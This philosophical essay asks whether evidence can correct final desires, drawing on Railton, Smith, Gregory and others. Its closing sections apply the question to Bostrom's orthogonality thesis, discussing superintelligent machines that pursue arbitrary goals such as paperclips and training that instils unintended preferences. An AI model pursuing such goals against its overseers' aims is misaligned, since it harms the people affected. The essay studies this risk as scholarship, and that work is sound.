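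We can test this by asking what she would have accepted as a substitute. Suppose that, before her promotion, someone had offered her an equally satisfying career as a botanist. If she wanted only satisfaction, she should have been indifferent between the two careers. But she might well have refused, because she wanted to be a partner and not merely to feel as she expected partners to feel. Her desire still depended on her expectation of satisfaction, since it faded when that expectation proved false. Similarly, you may care about a friend for her own sake and stop caring if she turns out to be cruel. It doesn't follow that the friendship was a means of obtaining kindness.

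So a desire can depend on an expectation without being instrumental, and the Humean's translation doesn't fit every case. But the Humean can still claim that disappointment merely causes the desire to fade. Railton needs to show that disappointment *corrects* the desire, and steps 1 to 3 don't show this, because the same process can make desires worse. As Railton points out, advertisers change what people want by surrounding watches with confident, attractive models, and propaganda can turn neighbours against each other. He counts a change as learning only if the person is responding to relevant evidence and the new valuations correspond to genuine values.

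Disappointment can mislead too. Hume observed that we value even excellent things less once we are used to them. The lawyer may have found partnership empty because it is empty, or because the thrill of any promotion soon fades. If she is depressed, most careers would probably seem empty to her. Her experience is evidence about partnership only if these other explanations are less likely.

Railton cites this remark, along with Hume's complaint that people want things "more according to their situation than their intrinsic value", to argue that Hume himself believed in mistaken desires. These passages are hard to reconcile with the view that Hume cared only about means. But in his remark about preferring the lesser good, Hume denied only that such a preference is contrary to *reason*. He could still think it foolish or ruinous to prefer a small pleasure today to a great one next year.

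Railton's account also works best for desires whose fulfilment the person will experience. Someone who wants her great-grandchildren to flourish will not be alive to be disappointed by the result. Railton thinks people can learn about more abstract ends if they can detect, even indirectly, that the reality differs from what they imagined. He claims to have shown only that learning is possible in core cases.

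### Wanting what is bad

All these theories connect wanting something with seeing it favourably. In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman objects that people can want things precisely because they think them bad. His main example is Satan. Anscombe had allowed that someone might say "Evil be thou my good", but thought we could ask what the good of evil was for him, and suggested it might be the freedom of an unsubmissive will. Velleman finds this Satan too sentimental, since at heart he still loves the good. Velleman's own Satan wants evil because it is evil and doesn't think it good in any way. Stocker describes a more ordinary case, a man who in a fit of guilt wants his own life to go worse.

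A defender of the appearance view can say that evil appears good to Satan although he judges it to be bad. This is natural to say of a drinker, who is tempted by the drink despite its harm, but less so of Satan, who is attracted to evil because it is bad.

Gregory has a better reply, since his theory concerns reasons rather than goodness. He says that Satan believes he has reasons to do bad things, and that the guilty man believes he has a reason to make his life worse, presumably that he deserves it. But Velleman could change the example to a man who says he wants to do something pointless because there is no reason to do it. Gregory would have to say that this man treats the absence of reasons as a reason, and so has confused beliefs. That may be right, though Velleman could insist that the man understands his situation well.

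Railton's theory most easily explains Satan's desire for evil, since he can expect evil to satisfy him without thinking it good. The guilty man's desire to suffer is harder to explain, because he seems to expect neither satisfaction nor benefit from suffering, unless it would relieve his guilt.

Perverse desires are a serious problem for the claim that *every* desire involves a favourable view of its object. They give less support to the Humean thesis that evidence cannot correct *any* final desire, because a philosopher could concede that evidence cannot correct Satan's desire and still maintain that it could have corrected the lawyer's.

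### Animals and infants

A hungry baby wants milk, but it seems far-fetched to say that it has opinions about value. Schroeder raises the same problem using the example of rats, which want to get away from cats but don't appear to represent anything as good. If rats can have desires without representing anything as good, we need a reason to think that people are different.

Oddie replies that when his cat stares at an empty bowl, the bowl appears empty to the cat, even if the cat has no concept of emptiness. People also see many more shades of colour than they have concepts for, and presumably acquire colour concepts from such experiences. Oddie suggests that we get our concepts of good and bad in the same way, from wanting things and being averse to them. Alternatively, the goodness may lie in the way desire presents something. Wanting food presents having it as good, just as seeing food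 presents it as being there, so what the cat wants need not involve a concept of goodness.

Gregory describes two ways to account for animal motivation. The generous account says that a dog can see an action as favoured in some respect, which would be a minimal belief about a reason. The stingy account says that animals have drives and not desires. He suggests that the generous account may suit chimpanzees and the stingy one salmon, and he thinks most of this also applies to very young children. One difficulty for the stingy account is that a baby's urge for milk looks very like some of the urges that move adults.

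Railton's theory can accommodate animals, because it requires only that a creature have expectations and adjust its desires to the results. A rat can be disappointed when a lever that used to deliver food stops doing so. If the resulting change in its desire counts as a response to evidence, then evidence can affect desires in creatures that make no judgements. But we probably would not call a rat irrational for pressing the lever after the food has stopped, so a Humean could accept that rats learn in this way without giving up any claim about rational criticism.

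### What the evidence is evidence of

On any of these theories, the lawyer's evidence has to be evidence *of* something. Oddie regards it as a virtue of the appearance theory that it doesn't settle what value is. The theory is consistent with the view that facts about value depend entirely on desires, the view that they are independent of desires, and the nihilist view that nothing has value. But these views have very different implications for whether evidence can correct a desire.

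If something is good for a person just because she now wants it, her desire can never be mistaken. For error to be possible, what is good for her has to depend on how she would respond in better conditions, such as after living the life she wants. On this view, the lawyer learned how she responds to a partner's life, and nobody was better placed to find that out. A colleague may thrive on the same work, so her discovery is no reason for him to give it up.

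This may be closer to Hume than it looks, because a Humean can say that the lawyer's tendency to respond in this way was part of what she wanted from the start. Williams's theory in *Affect, desire and interpretation* (2023) might support the Humean. On this theory, people have the desires that a correct interpretation would attribute to them, and which interpretation is correct depends partly on how good or bad things feel to them. If so, the lawyer's years of misery at the firm may be evidence that she never wanted the life as much as she thought.

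Berridge's findings support the opposite answer. If wanting and liking can separate, she may really have wanted a life she was never going to like. Her not liking it would then be a fact about her, but not about what she wanted. The theory that value depends on her responses would count this fact against her desire. A Humean will ask why people ought to want what they will like, unless they also want to like what they get. Most people do want that, so it is difficult to find a case that would decide the matter.

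The theory also has to accept whatever a person turns out to like. If the man who tortures a baby for fun enjoys it as much as he expected, his experience confirms his desire. Satan's experience likewise confirms his desire for evil if evil satisfies him. Anyone who thinks these desires are mistaken even when they satisfy the people who have them must appeal to a kind of value that doesn't depend on those people's responses.

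It is much harder to explain how people could learn about such value. Oddie thinks that desires supply the data. Formal principles, such as that A is better than C if A is better than B and B is better than C, don't tell us whether anything is better than anything else. So we need a counterpart to scientific observation, and he proposes that pleasure's appearing good is some evidence that it is good. When two lines look unequal, we can measure them with a ruler, and we know roughly how light carries information about their length to the eye. But when partnership appears good, it seems we can check this only against further appearances, such as how it strikes other people or how it strikes us when we are calmer. These comparisons may expose one person's bias, but they wouldn't expose an error that everyone shares.

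Shaw (2020), in *Desire and What it's Rational to Do*, argues that basic desires attune us to reasons for action because of their biological function. For example, if the function of hunger is to get us to eat when we need food, that might explain why hunger would be a fairly reliable guide, much as optics explains why vision is. The explanation is plausible for food and water but harder to extend to law firms, which are too recent for any desire to have evolved to detect their merits. Even for food, natural selection may have produced desires that track only what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, rather than what we have reason to do.

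Gregory's theory raises the same issue about reasons. He could combine it with Parfit's view that facts about our ends give us reasons in a sense we can't explain further. The torturer would then have a false belief about his reasons, but Gregory would still have to explain how the torturer could find out that it is false. The result is stranger if nihilism is true. No one would have any reasons, and someone who came to accept this would have evidence against all their desires at once.

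Some philosophers avoid these difficulties by denying that a desire has to represent value. *The Kantian's Desire* (2025) defends a reading of Kant on which desires may originate outside reason but get whatever weight they have in deliberation from reason. On such a view, the lawyer's desire might remain unchanged while she rightly stopped counting it in favour of staying. Her mistake would be the weight she had given it. This would fit people who leave a career and still miss it, but it doesn't contradict the Humean thesis, because evidence corrects her use of the desire rather than the desire itself.

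Railton suggests a different way to reduce what the theory has to prove. Epistemologists have largely stopped looking for beliefs that everyone must start from, and instead ask how people should respond to new experience given the beliefs they start with. Railton thinks we should treat desires similarly. There may be no final desires that everyone is rationally required to have, but there are better and worse ways to respond when we get what we wanted. This fits the lawyer well, since she would have been foolish to ignore ten years of disappointment. It is less useful for showing that the torturer is irrational, because he may start with different desires, get exactly what he expected, and have nothing to respond to.

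## Smith's case that final desires can still be criticised by reason

Michael Smith thinks that reason can criticise a man who tortures a baby for fun, even if the man has ignored no evidence. This is consistent with the Humean theory of motivation, which Smith defends, because the theory doesn't imply that every desire is free of fault. According to Smith, a final desire can be at fault because it doesn't cohere with the person's other attitudes, or because a good agent would want something else.

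Smith has defended this view in different ways. In *The Moral Problem*, he relied on coherence and on the prospect that fully rational people would all end up wanting the same things, and in his 2013 paper he relied on the nature of agency. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concludes that the answer in *The Moral Problem* was wrong and gives a new version of the argument from agency.

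### Pleasure, imagination and pursuit

Smith built on the work of the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that what a person has reason to do depends on what would motivate her if she deliberated correctly. Williams thought that deliberating correctly takes imagination as well as true beliefs.

A woman who knows all about living by the sea may have no wish to do it until she pictures it vividly. Smith points out in *A Puzzle about Internal Reasons* that Williams gives knowledge and imagination separate roles, and that it isn't obvious why a failure to imagine something would be a failure of reason.

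Smith explains it as a failure of coherence. On his view, a final desire combines a disposition to be pleased by something for what it is in itself with a disposition to bring it about. If the woman is disposed to be pleased when she imagines living by the sea, coherence requires her to be disposed to do what she believes would get her there.

If a Humean asks why people ought to want what they like, Smith can therefore reply that someone with only one of the two dispositions has only part of a final desire, and that her mind is less coherent than it could be. But it seems she could restore coherence just as well by losing her pleasure in the thought of the sea. And the torturer already meets the requirement of coherence, since he is pleased by what he imagines and sets about doing it.

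### General and unified desires

Smith added a requirement that Williams had not included, that final desires should be suitably general and form a unified set. Suppose a man wants his neighbours' children, his friends' children and the children he sees on the news to be well fed. He might come to want all children to be well fed, which would make sense of his narrower desires. If he found that he excluded children with red hair, and that nothing else he wanted supported the exception, Smith would expect him to drop it.

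Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, doubts that rationality requires our desires to form a system. Someone may be fond of greyhounds, poodles and Chihuahuas, each for its own sake, without any rational pressure to like Scottish terriers. Rationality also doesn't require us to give up conflicting desires, as it does with contradictory beliefs. A man with five dollars may want to give all of it to the Red Cross and all of it to another charity. He can't do both, but we wouldn't think better of him if he stopped wanting to help one of them. Hills concludes that a rational person can have unsystematic desires as long as she has some way of choosing between them when they conflict.

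Smith answers a similar criticism from Parfit by saying that only *some* final desires have to meet these requirements. People revise their basic moral principles to make them more general and coherent. Even philosophers who think that moral judgements express desires, not beliefs, have to allow that those desires are open to rational criticism. This seems a good answer to the example of the dogs, because a fondness for poodles isn't a moral principle. But the torturer could also say that his taste for fun isn't a moral principle.

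A cruel person's desires can also be very systematic. A man might enjoy hurting strangers but spare his nephews, for no reason he can connect with anything else he wants. He could unify his desires by sparing everybody or by hurting his nephews as well. If coherence is the only test, it gives him no reason to prefer sparing everybody. In an essay on Humean rationality, Smith left open whether practical coherence extends far enough to justify desires to act morally.

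### Convergence

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith answered the coherent torturer by holding that something is desirable only if everyone whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would want it. He introduced this condition because he thought a desire could be general and fit well with a person's other desires but still be arbitrary. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, quotes his remark that "arbitrariness, as such, always undermines normativity".

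Smith needed every *possible* rational being to converge on the same final desires, not just all actual people. If everyone alive wanted nothing but pleasure, their agreement would still be an accident, and people in other possible circumstances might all want something else.

To explain why they would, Smith relied on a further kind of coherence. In his view, to believe that something is desirable is to believe that you would want it if your desires were fully informed, coherent and unified. If you believe this but don't want the thing, your desire doesn't cohere with your belief, even if the belief is false. The man who decides that his brother's respect isn't worth having, but wants it as much as ever, is incoherent in this way. So when a good argument changes people's beliefs about what is desirable, we can expect their desires to change too. Smith hoped that moral arguments would improve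 as religious thinking declined and people became better at critical thinking. In the end, ideal reasoners would agree about what was desirable and want the same things.

If Smith is right that fully rational people would converge in their desires, the torturer wants something that none of them would want. But if they would not converge, it wouldn't follow that the torturer's desire is acceptable. On Smith's analysis, nothing would then be desirable for anyone, so kindness would be no more desirable than cruelty.

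Strandberg likes the strategy of explaining reasons in terms of rationality and rationality in terms of coherence, because it could give an informative account of what reasons are. But he doubts that Smith has clearly shown that coherence makes moral judgements both motivating and objective.

### Shinger and Shcanlon

Smith now thinks his argument for convergence fails. He imagines two excellent moral philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon. Shinger starts from the moral claims he is most confident of, considers Shcanlon's objections carefully, finds grounds for rejecting them, and ends up a utilitarian. Shcanlon reasons in the same way, finds grounds for rejecting Shinger's objections, and ends up with a morality based on principles that people could justify to one another. Each has coherent beliefs and wants what he believes to be desirable.

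If both reasoners are ideal, then ideal reasoners don't converge. To say that one of them is not ideal, Smith has to say what is wrong with that reasoner's premises, since coherent reasoning from bad premises leads to bad conclusions. The obvious complaint is that the premises don't lead to knowledge of what is desirable. But Smith defined the desirable as what ideal reasoners would want, so he can't use facts about what is desirable to decide who the ideal reasoners are.

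In *The Moral Problem*, Smith tried to exclude reasoners guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he never showed how to identify these faults without already assuming which desires ideal reasoners would share.

### The argument from the ideal agent

Smith's 2013 argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's moral convictions, starts from Thomson's observation that some kinds of thing have a built-in standard. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar steals without getting caught, but no pebble is better than another at being a pebble. The burglar example shows that these standards need not be moral.

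Smith thinks agents are like toasters in this respect. Agents act on their beliefs and desires, so a good agent is good at knowing the world she lives in and at satisfying her final desires in it. An *ideal* agent fully has both capacities and would exercise them in a wide range of circumstances, including ones in which she wanted different things.

A Humean can accept all this, but Smith argues that it leads to a contradiction if final desires can be for anything. Suppose a mother has a final desire to believe, right now, that her missing son is alive. If she were an ideal agent, she would have to believe that he is alive whether or not he is, so that she is sure to satisfy this desire. But she would also have to let her belief depend on whether he is alive, in order to exercise her capacity to know the world.

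Smith thinks the Humean's best reply is that we should judge an ideal agent on two separate scales, and that doing better on one may require doing worse on the other. He objects that an ideal agent's mind should be as coherent as possible, so we should accept this reply only if nothing could reduce the conflict. He believes a further final desire could reduce it. If the mother has a dominant desire not to interfere with her own capacity to know things, one that overrides whatever else she happens to want, she will leave herself free to find out what happened to her son.

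This determines which desire prevails, but the conflict remains. If the son is dead, she will know it, and her desire to believe otherwise will go unsatisfied. A Humean may say that even the best agent can't satisfy every desire she might have, and that this needn't mean her capacity to satisfy desires is defective.

Smith next considers someone who wants to believe something *next year*, whatever the evidence, and is already arranging to deceive himself. Smith thinks this person is as far from ideal as the mother. To be ideal now, an agent must be disposed to remain ideal later, as far as this depends on her. So she must also want not to interfere with her later thinking, and to make sure that she will still be capable of it.

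The same goes for her capacity to satisfy her desires. Smith imagines an agent who wants something to happen later, whatever she may want by then, and lays traps for her future self in case she changes her mind. This agent is also less than ideal, because an ideal agent wants to be able to satisfy her later desires too, provided that satisfying them doesn't involve this sort of interference.

Smith then extends the argument to other people. An agent directly controls only her present beliefs and desires. She can influence her own future beliefs and desires, but also other people's, and Smith sees no deep difference between the two. He thinks it would be ad hoc to limit an ideal agent's concern to her own future. She must therefore want not to interfere with anyone's capacities to know the world and satisfy their desires, and want to do what she can to ensure that others have these capacities.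 Smith calls these the desires to help and not to interfere.

Since what is desirable for a person is what her ideal counterpart would want, helping and not interfering are desirable for everyone. The baby wants the pain to stop and the torturer prevents this, so the torturer lacks a desire he has reason to have. Smith also derives some ordinary duties, such as keeping promises. If a man promises to meet a friend at the cinema and then can't be bothered to go, he gives her a false belief about where he will be. She acts on it and loses the chance to spend the evening on something else she wanted.

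### Bukoski's objections

Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith’s Constitutivism*, argues that Smith assumes too much of what he sets out to prove. Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism’s Misunderstood Resources*, defends Smith against this charge, though she isn't convinced that his project succeeds.

Bukoski asks why an ideal agent must be able to *remain* ideal. A good missile does not preserve itself, because it has to blow up to do its job. Unless Smith can explain why agents are different, he seems to have chosen the conception of agency that makes it easiest to derive a morality.

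Lindeman answers that even a missile's guidance system has to last until the missile reaches its target. A capacity must last until its work is finished, and she argues that an agent's work is never finished. Telling a joke ends with the punchline, but spending time with friends is never complete, even though everyone eventually goes home. She thinks final desires are usually like this. Caring for your family and looking after your health, unlike eating a peach, are things you can't finish.

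This is persuasive about family and health, but Hume put no limits on what a person might want for its own sake. A man whose only final desire is to see his brother's killer convicted can fully satisfy it, and after the verdict he may not care whether he can want or know anything else. Lindeman could say that agents have the function of realising whatever desires they may come to have. But Bukoski could then ask why a man who has everything he wants is a worse agent if he doesn't prepare for desires he doesn't have.

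Bukoski also objects to Smith's step from one's own future to other people. Your relationship to your future self differs in obvious ways from your relationship to other people, mainly because your future self is you. If Smith calls these differences irrelevant without explaining why, he may be assuming that agents ought to be impartial.

According to Lindeman, Smith doesn't need to deny the differences, because he can appeal to the fact that people depend on one another. If you damage someone's ability to think or act, you may damage your own later, because you may need her help. Since you can't know in advance whom you will need, only an agent who wants to help everyone and interfere with no one has done everything in her power to remain ideal. This holds even though you will almost certainly never need most people, because an ideal agent has to be ready for every possibility, however remote.

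But this makes concern for others look like insurance, and it's unclear why an agent who needs insurance must want other people's good for its own sake. Lindeman answers that an agent who cared only about her own capacities would sometimes fail to notice that another person's capacities mattered to hers. But Lindeman acknowledges in a note that someone you help may later use her abilities to hinder you, and Smith has to explain why this danger doesn't count against helping her.

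### Why anyone should want what an ideal agent wants

Even if every ideal agent has these desires, the torturer may ask what that has to do with him. Bukoski thinks Smith uses "ideal agent" to mean an excellent specimen of the kind *agent* in his argument from agency, but a fully rational agent in his theory of reasons. On that theory, we should want what our fully rational selves would want. It doesn't follow that we should want what an excellent specimen of an agent would want.

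Smith requires a fully rational person to have all the relevant true beliefs because someone who lacked them could form good views about what is desirable only by luck. Lindeman argues that a fully rational person needs the desire to protect her own thinking for the same reason. Without it she would also depend on luck, because she might damage her judgement to get something else she wants. This is a good reply for that desire, but whether it also covers the desire to help strangers depends on Lindeman's argument that we might need them.

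Enoch, in *Constitutivism on Rabbits Hats and Holy Grails*, asks the more basic question of why we should care about the function of agency at all. He had earlier imagined "shmagents", beings very like agents but without the features from which philosophers such as Smith derive reasons. Someone who learns that agents must want to help others might ask why he shouldn't be a shmagent. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that constitutivism is not in trouble even if there is no reason to be an agent.

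Lindeman similarly holds that Smith only has to explain why everyone has certain reasons, not make anyone care about agency, and that he can do so by combining his account of agency with an independent theory of what reasons are. Enoch objects that people who want to know why they should care will not be satisfied to hear that this is what "reason" means. They probably won't be, but a theory of reasons can be true without persuading the torturer to care about reasons.

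### The 2024 version

Smith's new argument compares theories of reasons by the ideal agents they describe. He thinks everyone can agree that an ideal agent robustly does what she has most reason to do, meaning that she would still do so if her circumstances were different. Other things being equal, one theory is better than another if it explains as much with fewer assumptions, or if its ideal agents are more robust.

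Smith grants that the Humean's ideal agent can be very capable. This agent knows how to get what he wants, his final desires are general, unified and coherent, and he has self-control. His self-control need not be mysterious. When he notices that he doesn't most want to do what he believes he has most reason to do, he might pinch himself, and the pain might bring his desires back into line with that belief.

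But even this agent needs luck. What he wants at thirty may lead him to destroy something he will need at fifty. Other people may get in his way unless their desires happen to harmonise with his, he can dominate them, or he lives out of their reach. A Humean could stipulate that ideal agents want to help and not to interfere, but can't say that an agent who lacks these desires is open to criticism.

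Smith proposes this, and adds that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. If an agent loses his desire not to interfere, he still has most reason not to interfere, so he can now use self-control to refrain. His neighbours can do the same if they lose theirs. Everyone is then more likely to be able to do what they have reason to do. The theory also needs no facts about value beyond those that a natural science could in principle describe.

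It is questionable whether robustness is a sign that a theory of reasons is true. If a theory implied that the only thing anyone had reason to do was to keep trying, it would be very hard to prevent its ideal agent from doing so, but few people would accept the theory on that ground. Smith also requires a theory to explain as much as its rivals, which may exclude this one. A Humean can still reply that his ideal agent is fragile because getting what one wants depends on other people, and that having cooperative neighbours doesn't make someone a better agent. Smith claims only that his conception is better than the Humean one, and leaves the argument that it is the best of all for another occasion.

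In the new theory, all possible ideal agents still converge on wanting to help and not to interfere, but beyond that they may want very different things. Smith says he was wrong to find this arbitrariness objectionable, because it is up to each of us to decide how to live. He also grants that his argument leaves vague how much help people owe one another and how to weigh it against their own projects. He thinks further philosophy may settle some of this, and that people will have to agree on social rules for the rest.

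### Criticism without new evidence

If Smith is right about the torturer, Smith's criticism of him differs from the kind Railton's lawyer could make of her own ambition. She had to work at the firm to find out what a partner's life was like. The torturer doesn't need to discover anything about torture or babies, because his fault is that he lacks a desire every ideal agent has. Smith holds that we can know a priori that every ideal agent has this desire, by thinking about what an agent is. The man who makes an exception of red-haired children can find the fault in his desires by comparing them with one another, without learning anything new about the children.

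Evidence does have an indirect role. Given Smith's Inheritance Thesis, a good argument about ideal agents would give the torturer a reason to want not to interfere. He could even get this reason from a philosopher he had grounds to trust. But the argument or testimony would be evidence about what an ideal agent wants, and it would bear on his desire only because of what Smith takes "desirable" to mean.

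For most other final desires, Smith's present view is close to Hume's. Suppose a woman wants above all to collect bottle tops. Smith has no objection to this desire if she helps other people as she should, doesn't interfere with them, has coherent desires, and is still pleased when she vividly imagines her collection. If she meets these conditions, no further fact about bottle tops would give him a reason to object.

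## How the argument is used to defend the orthogonality thesis

If no fact about bottle tops could show that a woman is wrong to want them above all else, perhaps no fact about paperclips could show that a machine is wrong to make them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis because he pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes. If the thesis is true, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or make as many paperclips as possible.

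Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A machine that is intelligent in this sense is good at predicting what will happen and working out how to achieve its goals, whatever they are. He allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

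### The objection that the Humean theory blocks

Many people expect a very intelligent machine to realise that there are better things to do than make paperclips. Bostrom considers an objection of this kind, which we can set out in steps:

1. A sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, for instance that it is wrong to kill people for the sake of paperclips.
2. Anyone who has these beliefs necessarily has the corresponding motives.
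3. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would have those motives, whatever goal its designers gave it.

Bostrom points out that the Humean theory of motivation would defeat the objection at step 2. If beliefs never motivate without a desire, the machine could believe that killing is wrong but have no motive to avoid it. In a note, he cites Smith, Lewis and Sinhababu as recent defenders of the theory.

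Not all of these philosophers' claims support his conclusion, though. Smith's thesis P1 allows a belief to *produce* the desire that someone acts on, so a rational machine might come to want not to kill because it believed that killing was wrong. Sinhababu's principle that reasoning can't produce a desire from beliefs alone would rule this out, but Sinhababu doesn't think it holds for every possible agent, so we can infer little about machines from it.

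The Humean thesis about final desires isn't quite what Bostrom needs either. It is about whether evidence can make a desire irrational, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and irrational agents are possible. Even if the evidence made it irrational for a machine to keep wanting paperclips, the machine might still want them and be very good at getting them.

Bostrom needs only a much weaker claim than either Humean one. Step 2 says that certain beliefs *necessarily* bring certain motives, so one possible agent who has the beliefs but lacks the motives would refute it. If Smith is right about the depressed woman who still believes she ought to visit her brother, such agents already exist.

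### Three ways to do without Hume

Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis can draw support from the Humean theory but doesn't presuppose it. He describes three ways the thesis could be true even if beliefs can motivate by themselves.

The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. For example, a machine might have some motive to spare people because it believes that killing is wrong, but a much stronger desire for paperclips. This is certainly possible at some level of intelligence, since people often do what they believe is wrong, but it is less clear that it is possible at every level. If we could make a drug addict vastly more intelligent, we couldn't take for granted that his craving would stay as strong. Calling the desire "overriding" also assumes that the agent wouldn't weaken it, but if moral beliefs can motivate, they might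 motivate the agent to find a way to do so.

A machine might also be highly intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Bostrom suggests this could be true even if there are objective moral facts that move anyone who fully comprehends them, because an agent could be excellent at planning but lack some faculty that full comprehension requires. This seems to me his most useful suggestion, because it makes us consider what an agent has to know to predict and plan. To plan around human beings, a machine would have to predict what they will call wrong, but it is not obvious that it would have to believe that anything *is* wrong.

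Finally, Bostrom imagines a mind so alien that nothing in it plays the role of beliefs or desires, so theories about how the two are related would not apply to it. But it is hard to see how a system could reason about how to achieve its ends without one state that represents how things are and another that sets its goal. On Smith's functional account, these would probably count as a belief and a desire, however strange the machine was in other ways. A machine might still steer reliably towards some result without separate states of these kinds, and that may be enough for Bostrom's purpose.

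### The man who doesn't care about Tuesdays

Bostrom formulated his thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers think rationality requires more than skill in choosing means. He illustrates the difference with an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

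Parfit thought this man's preferences irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and asks us to grant only that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. Suppose he needs a tooth out. He makes a terrible choice but plans it well. He compares dentists, finds the best one, and books a Tuesday appointment without anaesthetic because the injection would leave him slightly sore on Wednesday.

His plans need not defeat themselves, even though on Tuesday morning he will care about the pain and want to cancel. He can foresee this on Monday and arrange things so that he can't back out. Anyone who regards such foreseeable reversals as a failure of instrumental rationality can instead consider a machine whose strange goal is the same every day.

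Parfit would have agreed with a critic who said that if the man were *fully* rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. But in Parfit's terms, the man could be procedurally rational without being substantively rational (responsive to the reasons there are). If so, someone who believes in objective reasons can accept the orthogonality thesis. To reject it, she would have to hold that enough procedural rationality leads to substantive rationality, and the examples of coherent people with dreadful aims make that hard to believe.

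### Whether the thesis is true by definition

Some critics complain that Bostrom has defined intelligence so as to exclude desires. If intelligence is by definition whatever produces beliefs and plans, then it doesn't produce final goals, but this follows only from how the word is defined. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) is a recent example of such a definition. It gives intelligence the task of optimising within a given goal and "wisdom" the task of asking whether the goal merits optimising, then appeals to the orthogonality thesis to argue that the two are distinct. The definitions already make them distinct, but systems that are very good at one task might still tend to be good at the other.

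Bostrom answers that he wants to know what different kinds of system would do, and that skill at achieving goals is the most relevant concept for this. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, makes the same reply more bluntly. If a machine can build structures that enclose a star to capture its energy, it makes no practical difference whether we call the machine intelligent or its ends reasonable.

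The article also states the thesis in a form that isn't true by definition. In this strong form, the thesis is that an agent with a given goal need not be any more complicated, or any less capable, than the difficulty of the goal requires. The argument for this begins with aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent that made paperclips for their own sake could do the same calculations and act on the results without being paid. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument about tiny titanium cubes. Someone who had to sell the cubes to feed a family wouldn't stop after deciding that cubes are boring.

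According to Arbital's article, the strong claim would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips for their own sake only because some defect stopped it from noticing that they are pointless, and the same defect made it worse at other things. The people whom the aliens pay don't need such a defect, because they want the money and can admit that paperclips are pointless.

For this reason, I don't think the argument is as independent of Hume as it looks. If desires are beliefs about reasons, as Gregory holds, the aliens' employees correctly believe that making paperclips will earn them money, while the agent that makes paperclips for their own sake may be wrong to believe it has reason to do so. The calculations about wire and factories are the same in both cases, but the agent needs something extra to put them to use. The two sides disagree about whether intelligence would correct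 that extra thing.

Another defence is that denying the thesis requires strong claims. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a restricted version, on which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies this must claim that there is some goal G for which no efficient agent could exist. A human society with a million years, huge resources and a very strong incentive would then be unable to build one. The society itself also couldn't achieve G, however motivated it was, because Armstrong counts a society as a kind of agent.

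These claims about paperclips do seem extraordinary, but Armstrong's opponent need not say that such a machine is impossible. She may think only that intelligence strongly tends to bring better goals, so the society would have to make a great effort to keep the machine from acquiring them. Armstrong also sets aside the dispute over whether there are objective moral truths, arguing that observation cannot currently settle it.

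Defenders often add that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maker, but this proves little, since we can also imagine someone who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which he denies. The article on Arbital takes up a similar worry, that arguments for the orthogonality thesis might equally show that brilliant minds could believe that 2 + 2 = 5. It concedes that one argument, from the number of possible minds, works no better for strange goals than for false beliefs about arithmetic. The other arguments are harder to apply to such beliefs, because a machine that added wrongly would miscalculate how much wire it needed, whereas wanting paperclips would not itself cause such mistakes.

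### If the argument from direction of fit succeeds

If direction of fit means that evidence cannot correct final goals, then knowledge alone would not correct a machine's final goal.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would not show which goals machines are likely to have. Bostrom says in a note that the orthogonality thesis is that most combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine any goal we liked. On Arbital's version, each goal has at least one possible agent that pursues it, so the possible agents include kind ones as well as makers of paperclips. The thesis does not claim that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated, though the word "orthogonal" may suggest this. A dog can have any name, but we should expect fewer dogs called Thursday than Max, because owners choose the names.

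Designers also try to choose their machines' goals, and most would prefer harmless machines. If these are no harder to build than dangerous ones, most machines may be harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares think current training methods tend instead to instil complex, unintended preferences. Their supplement treats this as separate from the orthogonality thesis, which implies nothing about how easy it is to instil any particular goal. Armstrong likewise thinks the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

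If the orthogonality thesis were false, that would not necessarily be good news. According to Arbital's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks that only some goals may remain stable in powerful agents that reflect on themselves, and that these may not include any that are friendly to people.

### If the argument fails

Even if evidence about value can count against a final desire, this threatens the orthogonality thesis only if the ability to take in such evidence comes with intelligence. On the theory that to want something is for it to appear good, things would have to appear good to the machine. On Railton's theory, the machine would have to favour things and adjust how much it favours them when they disappoint it. Neither is obviously necessary for prediction and planning.

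Gregory's theory is a greater threat to the orthogonality thesis, because an intelligent machine should be good at forming accurate beliefs. If its desire to make paperclips were a false belief about reasons, we might expect it to discover the error. But it isn't clear how it would, since being wrong about whether there is reason to make paperclips would never make it mispredict how many it will make. Gregory also allows that drives can move people without being desires, and a machine's goal might be more like a drive.

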